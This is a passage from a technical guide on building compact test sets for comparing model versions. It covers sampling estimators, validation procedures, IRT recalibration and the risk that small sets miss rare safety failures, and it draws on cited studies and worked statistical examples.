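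With the AIPW formula, a developer can choose items and correct the average at the same time. In the running example, the new version's results vary about twice as much among items the old version failed as among those it passed. Sampling the failed items at twice the rate (about 73 of them and 327 of the others) lowers the standard error from 1.31 to 1.26 points. The gain is small, so a developer who wants one simple method can reasonably use an even random sample with the old version as the control. This simpler method makes the interval for the new version's score 20% narrower in this example, about as much as Fisch and colleagues gained from a matrix of past models.

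## Testing a compact set against random samples and on newer models

Most methods of building a compact set assume something about the next model, for example that it will tend to pass or fail the same groups of items together, as past models did. A developer can test the assumption without new model runs by using models already in the response matrix. The matrix contains their results on every item, so the developer can estimate a model's full-suite score from the compact set alone and compare the estimate with the true score.

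### The validation procedure

1. Divide the past models into calibration models and test models, before choosing any items or fitting anything.
2. Build the compact set from the calibration models alone. This includes tuning penalties and picking the best of several random starts.
3. Estimate each test model's full-suite score from its results on the set, and record the error with its sign.
4. For each pair of test models, subtract the true difference from the estimated one, and record that error too.
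5. Draw several hundred random samples of the same size and repeat steps 3 and 4 with each.
6. Repeat the whole procedure with other splits of the models.

The split in step 1 largely determines the result. A random split puts models of every strength on both sides, and often leaves near-copies of the test models among the calibration models, so the task is easier than in real use. Calibrating only on models released before a cutoff date is closer to real use. Holding out a whole family checks whether the set depends on one developer's habits, and calibrating on the weaker half of the models checks what happens when models improve. For comparing versions, the best test cases are pairs of successive versions where only the older one was available for calibration.

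The random samples in step 5 should get the same analysis as the compact set. If the developer scores the compact set with a paired difference or a regression but takes plain averages of the random samples, any gain may come from the analysis rather than the choice of items. A single random sample is also a poor baseline, because its error is partly luck. It's better to draw many samples and report the average and 95th percentile of their errors.

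Step 4 is included because errors in single scores can cancel when two models are compared. Yauney and colleagues give the example of a small set that overestimates two models by 5 points each and still orders them correctly. In their data, 100 anchor points from MMLU-Pro were worse than random items at estimating single scores but better at ordering pairs of models.

### How far apart two models must be

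Rank correlation mostly reflects pairs of models that are far apart, so Yauney and colleagues grouped the pairs by their true difference, in steps of half a point, and measured how often a small set ordered the two models in a pair correctly. The minimum detectable ability difference (MDAD) is the smallest difference at which the set did so at least 80% of the time.

They tested anchor points, tinyBenchmarks and several other methods on four benchmarks, using results from 366 models for MMLU and 470 for the others. Each of the 50 trials used a new random split of the models and half of the benchmark's items. With ten items from MMLU, the MDAD was 20 points for random samples and 12.5 for tinyBenchmarks. Anchor points did best with ten items, but their MDAD was still about 6 points on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

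At around 250 items, the methods performed similarly. Random samples were competitive on all three of the larger benchmarks, and every method had an MDAD of 2 points or less. As the sets grew, anchor points did worse than the other methods. With 1,000 anchor points on MMLU-Pro, 47% of the clusters contained a single item, while the largest 10% of clusters contained half the benchmark, so a tenth of the answers received half the weight.

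Much of this was not visible in the rank correlations. With ten items from MMLU-Pro, tinyBenchmarks and random samples had the same rank correlation, but random samples had a much higher MDAD. Anchor points had a rank correlation of 0.73 on BIG-Bench Hard and only 0.43 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, yet the MDAD was about 6 points on both. Two models 6 points apart were equally easy to order on either benchmark, but GPQA had more pairs that were closer than that.

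Models of the same size are harder to tell apart. Yauney and colleagues compared 32 instruction-tuned models with 8 billion parameters, most of which scored between 27% and 40% on MMLU-Pro. With 25 items, every method had an MDAD of at least 5 points, and 51% of the pairs differed by less than 5 points. Most methods needed 1,000 items to reach an MDAD of 2 points, and 21% of the pairs differed by less than 2 points.

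Two versions of one model are usually easier to compare, because they agree on more items. For a random sample, the chance of getting the direction right is roughly $\Phi(|D|/SE)$, where $D$ is the true difference, $SE$ its paired standard error and $\Phi$ the normal distribution function. In the running example, with a true drop of 2 points, this chance is 80% with 141 items, 87% with 250 and 92% with 400. But 80% is a low standard for a release decision, because one comparison in five would get the direction wrong, and even those that get it right may measure a drop that can't be distinguished from zero.

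### Why some random samples are badly wrong

If random samples are this competitive, their main weakness is the occasional bad draw. Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Almost Enough?*, derive how often one occurs. Draw $k$ of $N$ items at random and let $E_m$ be the resulting error in model $m$'s score. Suppose that every model's results have the same variance $\sigma^2$ across items, and that the results of any two models correlate at $\rho$. Then

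$$\text{Var}(E_m) = c^2\sigma^2, \qquad \text{Cov}(E_m, E_l) = c^2\rho\,\sigma^2, \qquad c^2 = \frac{N-k}{k(N-1)}$$

The factor $c^2$ is the usual $1/k$ with the correction for a finite suite. Because models tend to pass the same items, $\rho$ is generally positive, and a sample with too many easy items raises every score at once. The average error over $M$ models, which they call the common shift, has variance

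$$c^2\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{M}\right)$$

Adding models shrinks only the second term. Testing fifty more models on an unlucky sample therefore doesn't average the error away.

In the running example, $\sigma^2$ is about 0.098. If all models correlated as strongly as the two versions do, at 0.59, the common shift for a sample of 400 of the 6,000 items would have a standard deviation of 1.2 points. About one sample in twelve would then make all the models look more than 2 points better or worse than they are.

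The covariance formula also gives the error in a difference between two versions, A and B:

$$\text{Var}(E_A - E_B) = c^2\sigma^2 + c^2\sigma^2 - 2c^2\rho\,\sigma^2 = 2c^2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$$

The error that the two versions share cancels in the difference between their scores. Under these assumptions, the error that remains is also uncorrelated with the shared error. If a sample is 4 points too easy, both scores come out about 4 points too high, and the expected difference stays correct.

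Real models don't all have the same variance and correlations, so the cancellation is only approximate. Suppose an unusually easy sample raises the old version's score by 4 points and the new version's by 4.4. This adds 0.4 points to the measured difference, about a tenth of the error in either score. An unusually easy or hard sample therefore distorts a single published score much more than a comparison between versions.

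### Choosing a balanced random sample

Ling and colleagues use this analysis to design BestRand, which draws many random samples and keeps the most typical one:

1. Draw a random pool of items, four times the size of the planned set.
2. Run five inexpensive models, the probes, on the pool and record each one's average.
3. Draw 128 random candidate sets from the pool.
4. Keep the candidate on which the probes' averages are closest to their averages on the whole pool.

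For a set of 400 items, the pool has 1,600 items and the probes need 8,000 runs, one and a third times as many as the full suite. A developer who already has results from five past models needs no new probe runs and can use the whole suite as the pool. If the probes' results explain a share $R^2$ of the variation in item difficulty, perfect balance would cut the variance of the common shift by the same share.

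The tests covered 70 benchmarks, with sets of 2–50% of the items. The table gives the average error in points on the 44 text benchmarks.

| Method | 2% of items | 10% of items | 50% of items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 7.37 | 3.17 | 1.05 |
| BestRand | 6.27 | 2.67 | 0.85 |
| tinyBenchmarks | 7.45 | 3.26 | 1.45 |
| Anchor points | 7.68 | 6.78 | 4.72 |

Averaged over all sizes, BestRand's error was 16% lower than that of a random sample on text benchmarks, 11% lower on multimodal benchmarks and 12% lower on agent benchmarks. The paper's figure of a 50% cut in the risk of a large error is an average over comparisons with three competing methods, including random sampling. Anchor points and tinyBenchmarks did poorly partly because every method had only five models to build its set from. With hundreds or thousands of models, the methods that learn from past results improved, and the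 best of them performed about as well as BestRand.

BestRand still had the lowest average error when the test models differed from the ones used to build the set. With newer test models, its average error was 1.73 points, against 2.01 for random samples and 2.27 for tinyBenchmarks. With stronger test models, the average errors were 1.74, 2.02 and 2.46 points. This is expected, because BestRand uses past models only to choose among random samples and never to predict a score.

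However, Ling and colleagues measured single-model errors and rankings. The gain for a paired difference is probably smaller, because BestRand works by reducing the common shift, most of which pairing already removes. Balancing the sample on the old version's results would help a little, about as much as using those results as a control variate.

### Informative items against random ones

Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Laplace-PSN-IRT*, compared random items with items selected by Fisher information. He refitted PSN-IRT, the neural version of item response theory, to results from 12 models on 29,309 items. PSN-IRT had earlier matched human preferences well with 1,000 informative items. He instead tested whether a small set could recover the ranking from all the items, which is closer to the purpose of a compact set.

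He also tried a correction to ordinary Fisher information, which treats each item's estimated difficulty as exact. Under that assumption, 88% of the items had almost no information at the strongest model's ability, because their fitted curves were flat there. Averaging the information over the uncertainty in each difficulty reduced that share to 6.5%. The table gives Kendall's tau between the ranking from the selected items and the full ranking, with models scored by ability.

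| Selection | 100 items | 400 items | 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher information | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Averaged Fisher information | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Random | 0.89–0.93 | 0.97–0.98 | 0.99 |

The correction helped a lot, but random items were still better. When he scored the models by plain pass rate, the averaged criterion came close to random selection but never reliably beat it.

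Mandujano Reyes points out that the full ranking came from the same fitted model that scored the small sets, so almost any reasonable sample could recover it. This explains why the random samples did so well, but not why the informative items did worse, since they had the same advantage. However, twelve models are very few, and the uncertainty estimates look too wide. Only 2 of the 66 pairs of models were clearly different by those estimates, even though a pass rate over 29,309 items has a standard error of at most 0.3 percentage points.

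### What happens on stronger models

The broadest comparison is by Zhang and colleagues, who tested 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, each with results from at least 84 models. In one experiment they calibrated the methods on a random three quarters of the models and tested them on the rest. In the other they calibrated on the weaker half and tested on the top 30%. The table gives the average error in points for five of the methods.

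| Method | Similar models, 50 items | Similar models, 200 items | Stronger models, 50 items | Stronger models, 200 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of a random sample | 4.8 | 2.1 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Regression on a random sample | 2.9 | 1.5 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| gp-IRT | 3.3 | 1.4 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| Weighted anchor points | 4.9 | 3.2 | 5.6 | 3.4 |
| AIPW | 3.3 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

A ridge regression, fitted on past models to predict full scores from answers to 50 random items, cut the error on similar models by 37% on average. Choosing the best of 10,000 random sets raised this reduction only to 42%, so most of the improvement came from the regression rather than the choice of items.

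On stronger models, the same regression had about three times the error of a plain average. The search through 10,000 sets, which had been the best method on similar models, was worse than the plain average on all 19 benchmarks. Only AIPW, which corrects its predictions with the new model's actual results, still beat random sampling on average. With 50 items, it did so on 18 of the 19 benchmarks and cut the error by 13%, but with 200 items the reduction was only 2%.

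A simplified calculation shows how one mechanism can produce both results. Suppose the calibration models average 50% on the suite, with a standard deviation of 8 points. A score from 50 random items has a standard error of 7.1 points. If $\rho$ is 0.5, half of that variance is common shift, and the regression can remove it, because it has the calibration models' scores on both the sample and the suite. This leaves noise of 5 points. The regression then pulls each estimate towards 50% by the factor

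$$\frac{8^2}{8^2 + 5^2} = 0.72$$

which lowers the typical error to 4.2 points, or 40% less than for the plain average. But a model whose true score is 80% gets an estimate of about 50 + 0.72 × 30 = 72%, which is 8 points too low.

This pull should weaken as the sample grows. With 200 items, the estimate for that model would be less than 3 points too low. Zhang and colleagues measured an error of 11.1 points with 200 items, so the patterns the regression learned from weak models probably didn't hold for strong ones either.

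Even on similar models, I would not count on the 37% for a comparison of versions.

Pairing already removes the common shift, so the regression no longer has the advantage of correcting for it. The regression's pull towards the average also shrinks changes, so a factor of 0.72 would turn a drop of 2 points into one of about 1.4.

On stronger models, 100 random items gave an error of 3.1 points, lower than any method achieved with 50. Zhang and colleagues write that random sampling with twice as many items beat every other method even on similar models, but there the plain average had a mean error of 3.3 points with 100 items, compared with 2.9 for the regression with 50.

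They also measured how similar each test model was to the calibration models. For two models that agree on a share $o$ of the items, and would agree on a share $e$ by chance given their pass rates, the similarity is

$$\frac{o-e}{1-e}$$

The two versions in the running example agree on 92% of the items and would agree on 80.4% by chance, so their similarity is 0.59. For nearly every method except the plain average, errors tended to be larger on models with low similarity. A developer can estimate a new version's similarity from a random sample. If it is well below that of the test models used in the validation, the results probably don't apply to the new version.

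### Stronger models and unfamiliar families

Bowyer and colleagues ran separate tests for new models that are only unfamiliar and for those that are also stronger. They compared their own item selection and kernel regression with other methods, using 30 calibration models and 10% of the items on up to seven benchmarks. The table gives the root-mean-square error in points.

| Method | Random split | Family held out | Calibrated on weaker half, tested on top 30% |
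|---|---|---|---|
| Item selection with kernel regression | 1.9 | 1.9 | 11.4 |
| gp-IRT | 2.4 | 2.6 | 4.3 |
| AIPW | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.6 |
| Average of a random sample | 3.5 | 3.3 | 3.8 |

Holding out a family, such as all the Qwen or Llama models, made almost no difference to the best method. Calibrating on the bottom half of models and testing on stronger ones raised its error sixfold. Kendall's tau for its ranking fell from 0.84 to 0.51, while tau for random samples stayed at about 0.76. Calibrating on the bottom 70% instead reduced the error only to 8.6 points.

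So the range of scores among the calibration models matters more than which companies made them. Bowyer and colleagues chose calibration models spread evenly across that range for their main tests. Other developers can easily do the same, but this doesn't help a developer whose next model will be better than every model in the matrix. Bowyer and colleagues recommend their method for checkpoints during training and for experiments on models below the frontier, where suitable past models exist.

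### Which case a lightly retrained version resembles

A new version of an existing model usually scores close to the old one, which seems to favour using a compact test set. The most direct evidence comes from coding agents, language models that repair software by reading files, editing code and running tests. In *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing*, Ayyad, Wang and colleagues (2026) chose small sets of tasks from an agent's earlier runs and tested them only on later runs.

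Their best simple method groups tasks by how many of the earlier runs solved them, then samples from each group in proportion to its size. The table gives the median error when the share of solved tasks is estimated from 10% of the tasks.

| What changed between runs | Random sample | Grouped by past results | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (reruns) | 5.1 points | 2.5 points | 51% |
| The model or its settings | 7.3 points | 5.0 points | 32% |
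| The agent's framework | 7.2 points | 4.2 points | 41% |

Past results therefore remained useful after real changes. They helped more after a change of framework than after a change of model, even though a new framework changes how the agent works. The apparent size of a change therefore does not reliably show how well past results will carry over. Grouping tasks by software project hardly helped, much as behaviour categories do little to reduce variance.

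Ayyad and colleagues then replaced the random draw within each group with the tasks nearest the group's centre, using embeddings of the agent's recorded actions on each task. With 5% or 10% of the tasks, this cut the average error by a further 3–11%. With 20% or 30%, the gain held when the model changed but disappeared when the framework changed. They also report worst-case errors 38–46% lower than those of an unlucky random draw. The reduction was 4–11% against a typical draw, which is the fairer comparison.

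Their data also show that predicting scores from old results can produce large errors. On the hardest sets of tasks, the earliest run solved 10%, but a later run with a newer Claude model solved 42%. Part of that rise was inevitable because the researchers had chosen those tasks because the earliest run mostly failed them. A method that copied the old results would still have underestimated the later score on these tasks by 32 points. Grouping tasks by old results avoids this problem because the estimate still comes from the new run.

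All these errors are for one version's score. When estimating the difference between two versions, grouping items by past results removes some of the same variance as pairing, so the gain should be smaller than 32%. In the running example it is only 7%.

A compact set is therefore likely to estimate a lightly retrained version's average score relatively well, provided that some calibration models score as high as that version. That condition often fails at a leading laboratory, where the old version may be the strongest model in the matrix. Similar scores also don't guarantee similar behaviour, and a set built from past models may have few items sensitive to a new kind of change.

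### A test on past pairs of versions

A developer can do much of this testing with its own past releases. For each pair of successive versions with full results, it can build the compact set using only models that existed before the newer version, estimate the change from that set, and compare the estimate with the true change. It doesn't need to simulate random samples, because the formula for the paired standard error gives their typical error exactly.

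Few developers have many such pairs. Suppose a compact set of 400 items has a typical error of 1.0 point over nine pairs, while random samples of that size would have 1.36. The set's measured error is 26% lower, but with only nine pairs, the 95% interval for its true typical error runs from about 0.7 to 1.8 points, so the set could easily be worse than a random sample. Showing a gain of that size would take about 28 pairs, or more if the errors are correlated, as they will be when two pairs share a version.

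Until a developer has that evidence, a random sample scored with pairing or a control variate is the better default. Its error is known in advance and doesn't depend on how closely the new version resembles past models. A compact set built from past results is easier to justify when the test is limited to fewer than about 100 items, where the measured gains were largest.

### Recalibrating over time

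Any compact set built from past models' responses goes out of date because models improve until they pass most of its items, some items leak into training data, and developers add new items to the suite. Each full run of a new version adds a row to the response matrix and lets developers check the compact set's estimate against the actual full-suite score.

Between full runs, the developer can add a small, new random sample of items to each test. With 100 items, the sample estimates the difference between versions with a standard error of 2.8 points, which is too noisy to check a single estimate from the compact set. But over eight releases, the average gap between the random and compact-set estimates has a standard error of about 1 point, if the compact set's own random error is small. The developer could then detect a lasting bias of 2 or 3 points in the compact set's estimates.

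For anchor points and regressions, recalibrating means rebuilding the set with the newer models included. The developer should then rescore the old version on the new set from its stored answers. Otherwise, comparing last year's estimate with this year's would mix the change in the model with the change in the set.

IRT needs more care, because a complete refit moves the scale. If stronger models join the calibration group and the developer again sets the average ability to 0, an unchanged model's ability might fall from 1.0 to 0.4. Fixed-parameter calibration, a method from educational testing, avoids this:

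1. Keep the difficulty and discrimination of the existing items as they are.
2. Run several models on both the new items and a set of existing ones.
3. Estimate each model's ability from the existing items alone.
4. Fit each new item's curve to the models' results, treating those abilities as known.

The new items are then on the old scale, so earlier ability estimates remain comparable. The models in step 2 should vary in strength. Even when the abilities and the item's discrimination are known exactly, the standard error of its difficulty with 20 models is about 0.45 if each model has a 50% chance of passing, and about 0.75 if each has a 90% chance.

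Keeping the old parameters is safe only while they still describe current models. The developer can check this by comparing predicted and actual pass rates for groups of existing items. If the fitted model predicts that a new version will pass 60% of a group of 200 items and it passes 75%, the gap is more than four standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The items may have leaked into the training data, or the version may have improved at that kind of item. Those items should not be used to link the old scale to the new one until someone has read the new version's answers.

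## Finding the failures a compact set will miss

A compact set can reproduce scores, rankings and differences well but still omit the few items on which a new version has started to give dangerous answers. Random sampling may miss these items by chance, or the selection method may exclude items of that kind. Even when the set includes them, the total score may not fall if the version has improved on other items.

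### Rare failures and small samples

Suppose the new version gives working weapon instructions on 12 of the suite's 6,000 items, and no earlier version did. The chance that a random sample of $n$ items contains none of these $K = 12$ items is

$$\frac{\binom{N-K}{n}}{\binom{N}{n}} \approx \left(1-\frac{n}{N}\right)^{K}$$

| Items in the sample | Chance of missing all 12 | Failing items the suite could still contain if the sample has none |
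|---|---|---|
| 100 | 82% | up to 175 |
| 400 | 44% | up to 43 |
| 1,200 | 7% | up to 13 |

The last column gives the largest number of failing items that a sample has at least a 5% chance of missing entirely. To reduce the chance of missing all 12 failing items to 5%, the sample needs about 1,325 items, or 22% of the suite. A smaller sample can estimate the average pass rate precisely and still miss all 12, because together they change the rate by only 0.2 points.

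Random variation in the answers makes a miss more likely. If each of the 12 items produces the harmful answer in only half of all runs, a sample of 400 contains no harmful answer 67% of the time instead of 44%. A failure can also go unnoticed even when its item is in the sample. In the running example, a sample of 400 contains about 20 broken items, and the weapon instructions might be one of them. Someone has to read those answers, or the scoring rule has to mark severe failures separately.

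When a sample contains no failures, the developer can still calculate an upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of $n$ safe answers in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The bound is 0.75% for 400 items and 8.7% for a single category with 33 items, so finding no failures in that category rules out only a large problem. Even after 6,000 safe answers, the failure rate on similar prompts could still be as high as 0.05%, or 500 failures per million requests.

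The bound requires a random sample. If a developer chose 400 items for how informative they are or where they fall in a cluster, safe answers on all of them do not bound the failure rate in the rest of the suite.

### Searching where failures concentrate

Measuring a very low failure rate with random items takes a large number of them. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) use fewer by sampling more heavily where failures are common. They turned nine school mathematics problems into templates with changeable names and numbers, each with about 100,000 variants. Errors often clustered on a single value. In a problem about juggling balls, 82% of the errors by gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, occurred when one of the fractions was 2/7.

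Their procedure, the cross-entropy method, works as follows:

1. Draw variants evenly, run the model and record the failures.
2. Raise the probability of the names and numbers that appear in failed variants.
3. Repeat for ten rounds, drawing each time from the updated probabilities.
4. Mix in some even draws, so that every variant keeps a chance of selection.
5. Estimate the failure rate, multiplying each failure by its original probability divided by its new one.

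The last step removes the bias from oversampling, just as the Horvitz–Thompson weights do.

Oversampling helps more with finding examples of a failure than with measuring its rate. The fraction in the juggling problem has 31 possible values. By a rough calculation, if half of all draws used 2/7, the developer would see about 13 times as many failures in the same number of runs. But the variance of the estimated rate would fall only by a factor of 2.5, because the 18% of failures at other values would get large weights. Kim and colleagues report efficiency gains of 2.4 to 5.4 times for this model and problem.

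Their largest saving, a factor of 156, was for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on a problem about harvesting fruit. Each result was a majority vote over 16 answers, which removes occasional errors and leaves consistent ones. With votes over four answers, the saving on the same problem was only 6%. A safety test usually has to count every harmful answer, so the smaller figure is more relevant. The method also saved almost nothing on a problem where the same model's errors were spread more evenly.

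Kim and colleagues name safety guardrails as a future use but tested only mathematics. A safety version would need templates whose topic, language and framing can be varied. It would also need a first failure, because the method changes its sampling probabilities only after a round that finds one. The method is therefore best suited to exploring a failure that has already appeared once.

### Items that every past model passed

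If every past model passed an item, any change in a new version's result on it is a new failure. Yet selection methods usually remove these items first, because they don't help to rank past models. If a fitted IRT model gives such an item a discrimination of 1 and a difficulty of −6, the item carries 0.0025 units of Fisher information at ability 0, compared with 0.09 for an ordinary item in the running example.

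Suppose the 12 weapon failures all fall among 200 blunt requests that every past model refused. A set that excludes those requests misses the failures, whether it has 400 items or 4,000. Anchor points are hardly better, because one anchor might represent all 200 items. That anchor has a 6% chance of being one of the 12 failing items. If it is, the estimated pass rate falls by 3.3 points rather than the correct 0.2. Otherwise, the estimate doesn't change.

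Filters of this kind are common. Spagliardi and colleagues discard items with almost no variance before building their fixed sets, and *A Taxonomy and Taxonomy-Guided Benchmark Reduction for Spreadsheet Tasks* (2026) drops tasks with zero variance. *FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) kept only the 1,253 of 2,664 tasks that at least one of four frontier models had failed.

A perfect record on an item is also weaker evidence than it looks. If 100 independent models pass the item, the upper bound on the failure rate among similar models is 3%. If many of the models are near-copies and together amount to only 18 independent ones, the bound is 15%. Neither bound applies to a version whose training has changed the behaviour the item tests.

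In its safety report on ChatGPT agent, OpenAI says that its recent models handle its standard set of disallowed requests almost perfectly, so the set is no longer useful for detecting incremental changes. OpenAI still ran the set and published the results, which seems right because a sudden drop on such items would be a clear warning.

### Losses that cancel in the total

In the running example, a compact set with no items from the damaged category misses the 2-point drop. But even the full suite's overall score would not change if the other eleven categories had each gained about 2.2 points, because those gains would offset the 24-point loss.

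OpenAI's results for o1 and o3, two of its reasoning models, show a similar pattern. On a set of difficult harmful requests, both gave safe answers 92% of the time. But o3 scored lower than o1 on threatening hate speech (82% against 91%) and higher on instructions for self-harm (100% against 85%). Someone who compared only the totals would have missed these differences. Some of them may be noise, since categories can be small. In another category in the same report, o4-mini refused 28 of only 30 prompts, which gives a 95% interval of 79% to 98%.

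A model's scores normally differ widely between categories. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) reports that many models scored below 0.10 on advice in heavily regulated industries and on automated decision-making, while nearly all scored above 0.75 on non-consensual nudity. In *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (2025), the model with the best average gave safe answers 86.2% of the time, but its scores across the ten areas had a standard deviation of 21.1 points.

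The risk grows when a developer optimises the total score. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an overall score that gives equal weight to categories such as instruction-following and safety. The developer used it to compare model variants and to guide hill-climbing, which means repeatedly keeping changes that raise a score. With equal weights, a change that adds 5 points to instruction-following and takes 4 from safety raises the overall score.

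A single IRT ability has the same weakness, and a small set chosen to estimate it may not test most categories at all. AIR-Bench has 314 fine-grained risk categories, so the six items that ranked models well on it covered at most 2% of them. *Hierarchical Compression of Vision-Language Model Benchmarks* (2026) selects the eight of 18 image-and-text test categories that best preserve the ranking of models. Those eight omit visual reasoning entirely, yet their ranking correlates at 0.96 with the ranking from all 18. A high rank correlation therefore doesn't show that a set covers every behaviour.

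### Evidence from compact sets

Saban's experiment comes closest to directly testing whether small sets reveal particular kinds of failure. He grouped tasks mainly by which of 18 models had failed them, leaving out one model at a time. He then used a small set to rank the groups by how often the left-out model failed them, and compared this ranking with the true one. The table gives Kendall's tau between the two rankings.

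| How the tasks were chosen | 25 tasks | 50 tasks | 100 tasks | 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| Stratified by source benchmark | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| By Fisher information | 0.00 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.94 |
| With a quota for each group | 0.33 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.82 |

With 25 tasks, selection by information did not recover the order at all because, Saban explains, it ignores the groups. With 500 tasks (40% of those available), it did better than the quotas.

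The result for quotas with 50 tasks is uncertain for two reasons. The method is meant to take at least three tasks from each group, but the 25 reported groups would then need at least 75 tasks. The score also falls when the set grows to 100 tasks. The safer conclusion is that small sets need some rule to ensure coverage, and stratifying by source benchmark is a simple one that worked nearly as well at most sizes.

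These tasks covered mathematics, science, coding and following instructions. No published study seems to have run the corresponding test on a behavioural suite, which would mean taking pairs of real versions, finding those in which one behaviour got worse, and counting how often a compact set revealed it. The closest evidence on safety is the person-fit experiment by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, but they had planted the change themselves.

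### Evidence from software testing

Software engineers have found that planted changes may be easier to detect than real ones. Large programs can have thousands of automatic tests, and running them all after every change is slow. Test-suite minimisation removes tests that look redundant, for example because the remaining ones still run every line of code that the full suite runs. Early experiments disagreed about how much this reduces a suite's ability to reveal faults. One found no significant reduction, but Rothermel and colleagues minimised suites of various sizes for several programs and found that the reduction could be severe.

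Researchers had long measured this loss by planting faults. Shi, Gyori and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Test-Suite Reduction in Real Software Evolution*, instead used 1,478 failed builds from 32 open-source projects. A build is an automatic run that compiles and tests the program, usually after a code change. They minimised each project's suite at one or more points in its history and checked which later failures the smaller suite would have caught.

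Test suites cut to about half their original tests, while keeping the same code coverage, caught only 2.7% fewer planted faults. But in 21–26% of real failed builds they would have missed every failing test, and in 45–52% they would have missed at least one. The true share of builds with a missed fault lies between these figures, because several tests can fail for the same reason. One project kept 334 of its 753 tests, and in a later build the only test that failed was one of those removed.

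Shi and colleagues found no good way to predict how many failures a reduced test suite would miss. The suite's size explained at most 45% of the variation between suites, and the share of planted faults it missed explained at most 25%. Its past record of missed failures explained up to 57%. With hindsight, a suite of about 20% of the tests would have caught every failure, but nobody could have known in advance which tests to keep.

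The comparison with language models is loose. These engineers removed tests based on code coverage, not past results. Retraining can also affect many similar prompts at once, so the remaining items may reveal a problem that first appears elsewhere. But language models have no equivalent of code coverage to show which items depend on the behaviour that changed. The software results are still a good reason not to trust a compact set just because it detects planted changes.

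### Safeguards and their costs

A minimum quota for each category prevents a set from omitting one. With 12 equal categories and a few hundred items, the quota requires almost no extra items, but it requires more as the number of categories grows. Ten items for each of AIR-Bench's 314 categories would take 3,140 of its 5,694 items. *Requirements Coverage-Guided Minimization for Natural Language Test Cases* (2025) found that covering every stated requirement helped minimized software test suites detect more faults. But some suites needed at least 30% of their tests to cover all their requirements.

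The developer should draw the items within each category at random. Choosing them for their information will leave out items that every past model passed, even with a quota for each category.

Critical rules need their own fixed items, which the developer runs on every version. Including all 200 blunt weapon requests would catch the 12 failures in the earlier example, provided they recur on every run. Adding 400 random items from the rest of the suite would bring the total to 600, or 10% of the full run. The 200 items should form their own stratum with a weight of 200/6,000, so that they don't distort the overall estimate.

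Testing a rule with several different prompts is better than running one prompt repeatedly. If a version breaks the rule 10% of the time on every relevant prompt, 12 prompts will show at least one failure 72% of the time. Repeating a single prompt 12 times gives the same chance in that case, but it will miss the weakness if only other wordings trigger it. Fixed items can also leak into training data. *Scalable Similarity-Aware Test Suite Minimization with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that in software testing, keeping every test that detects a known fault doesn't guarantee that a suite will detect future faults.

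The developer can therefore redraw the random part for each version. A fixed sample of 400 that misses the 12 failing items will miss them in every release. With a new draw each time, the chance of missing all 12 three times in a row is about 8%. Redrawing requires no extra runs if the old version's results on the full suite are on file. Otherwise, the old version has to run on the new items too, which doubles the number of runs. Even with redrawing, the first release with the problem may reach users before any test detects it.

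When one of these items fails, the developer can run a targeted search. They write variants of the item with different topics, languages and framings, run them, and concentrate further runs on the kinds that fail. Testing a hundred variants takes as many runs as testing a quarter of the 400-item sample. The developer should exclude the variants' failure rate from the overall estimate unless they know how likely each variant was to be selected.

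Model-fit checks need no extra runs, only a fitted IRT model. For each item, the developer compares the result $x_j$ with its predicted chance $P_j$ of a pass:

$$r_j = \frac{x_j - P_j}{\sqrt{P_j(1-P_j)}}$$

A fail on an item with a 60% predicted chance of passing gives −1.2, which is unremarkable, but a fail at 99.5% gives −14, so someone should read that answer first. The same comparison works for categories. In the running example, an ability of −0.2 predicts about 4 failures among 33 items from the damaged category, but about 11 occur. If the item parameters were exact, the chance of that many failures would be about 0.1%, low enough to stand out even after correcting for twelve categories. The parameters are uncertain in practice, so the evidence is weaker. The check can't detect failures on items the version never ran.

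Past results may be a poor guide to performance on a new kind of task. When a method's requirements aren't met, Ling and colleagues advise in their survey testing unsupported tasks directly, using broader random samples, or drawing no conclusion. If a safety rule has changed, this means running every test item that concerns it.

### Whether savings can pay for broader coverage

Supporters of compact sets reply that running redundant items wastes money that could pay for testing more kinds of behaviour. Spagliardi and colleagues make this argument and note that a thorough safety evaluation usually needs several benchmarks.

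Suppose a developer has 15 suites of 6,000 items each and a budget of 6,000 runs. A new failure affects 12 items in one suite, but the developer doesn't know which suite. Running one suite in full has a 1 in 15 (7%) chance of finding the failure, while running 400 random items from each suite has a 56% chance. Running one suite in full is better only if the developer is more than 56% sure that suite contains the failure.

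The reply is right about random samples, but not about sets that exclude every item past models passed, because a failure on those items would go unnoticed in all 15 suites. The developer also has to use the savings to run the other suites, which must already exist and have reliable scoring rules. To find out whether a severe failure is new, the developer can run the old version several times on each failed item, rather than on all 6,000 items.

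The argument also depends on which items count as redundant. Twenty rewordings of one request are probably redundant for most purposes, but items that past models passed and failed together may not be, because a new version can pass some and fail others. In *Hierarchical Compression of Vision-Language Model Benchmarks*, average scores on individual items correlated at only 0.12 to 0.46 between model families, so different items were hard for different families. Items may therefore look interchangeable within one family without being so in another. Before removing a group of items as redundant, a developer can check whether earlier pairs of versions also passed and failed them together, especially pairs where a behaviour got worse.

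## Setting the size, the stopping rule and the full run

How many items a test needs depends on three values that the developer chooses before running the new version: the smallest difference that matters, the false-alarm rate (the chance of reporting a change when there is none), and the power (the chance of detecting a change of the chosen size).

### From the smallest difference to a number of items

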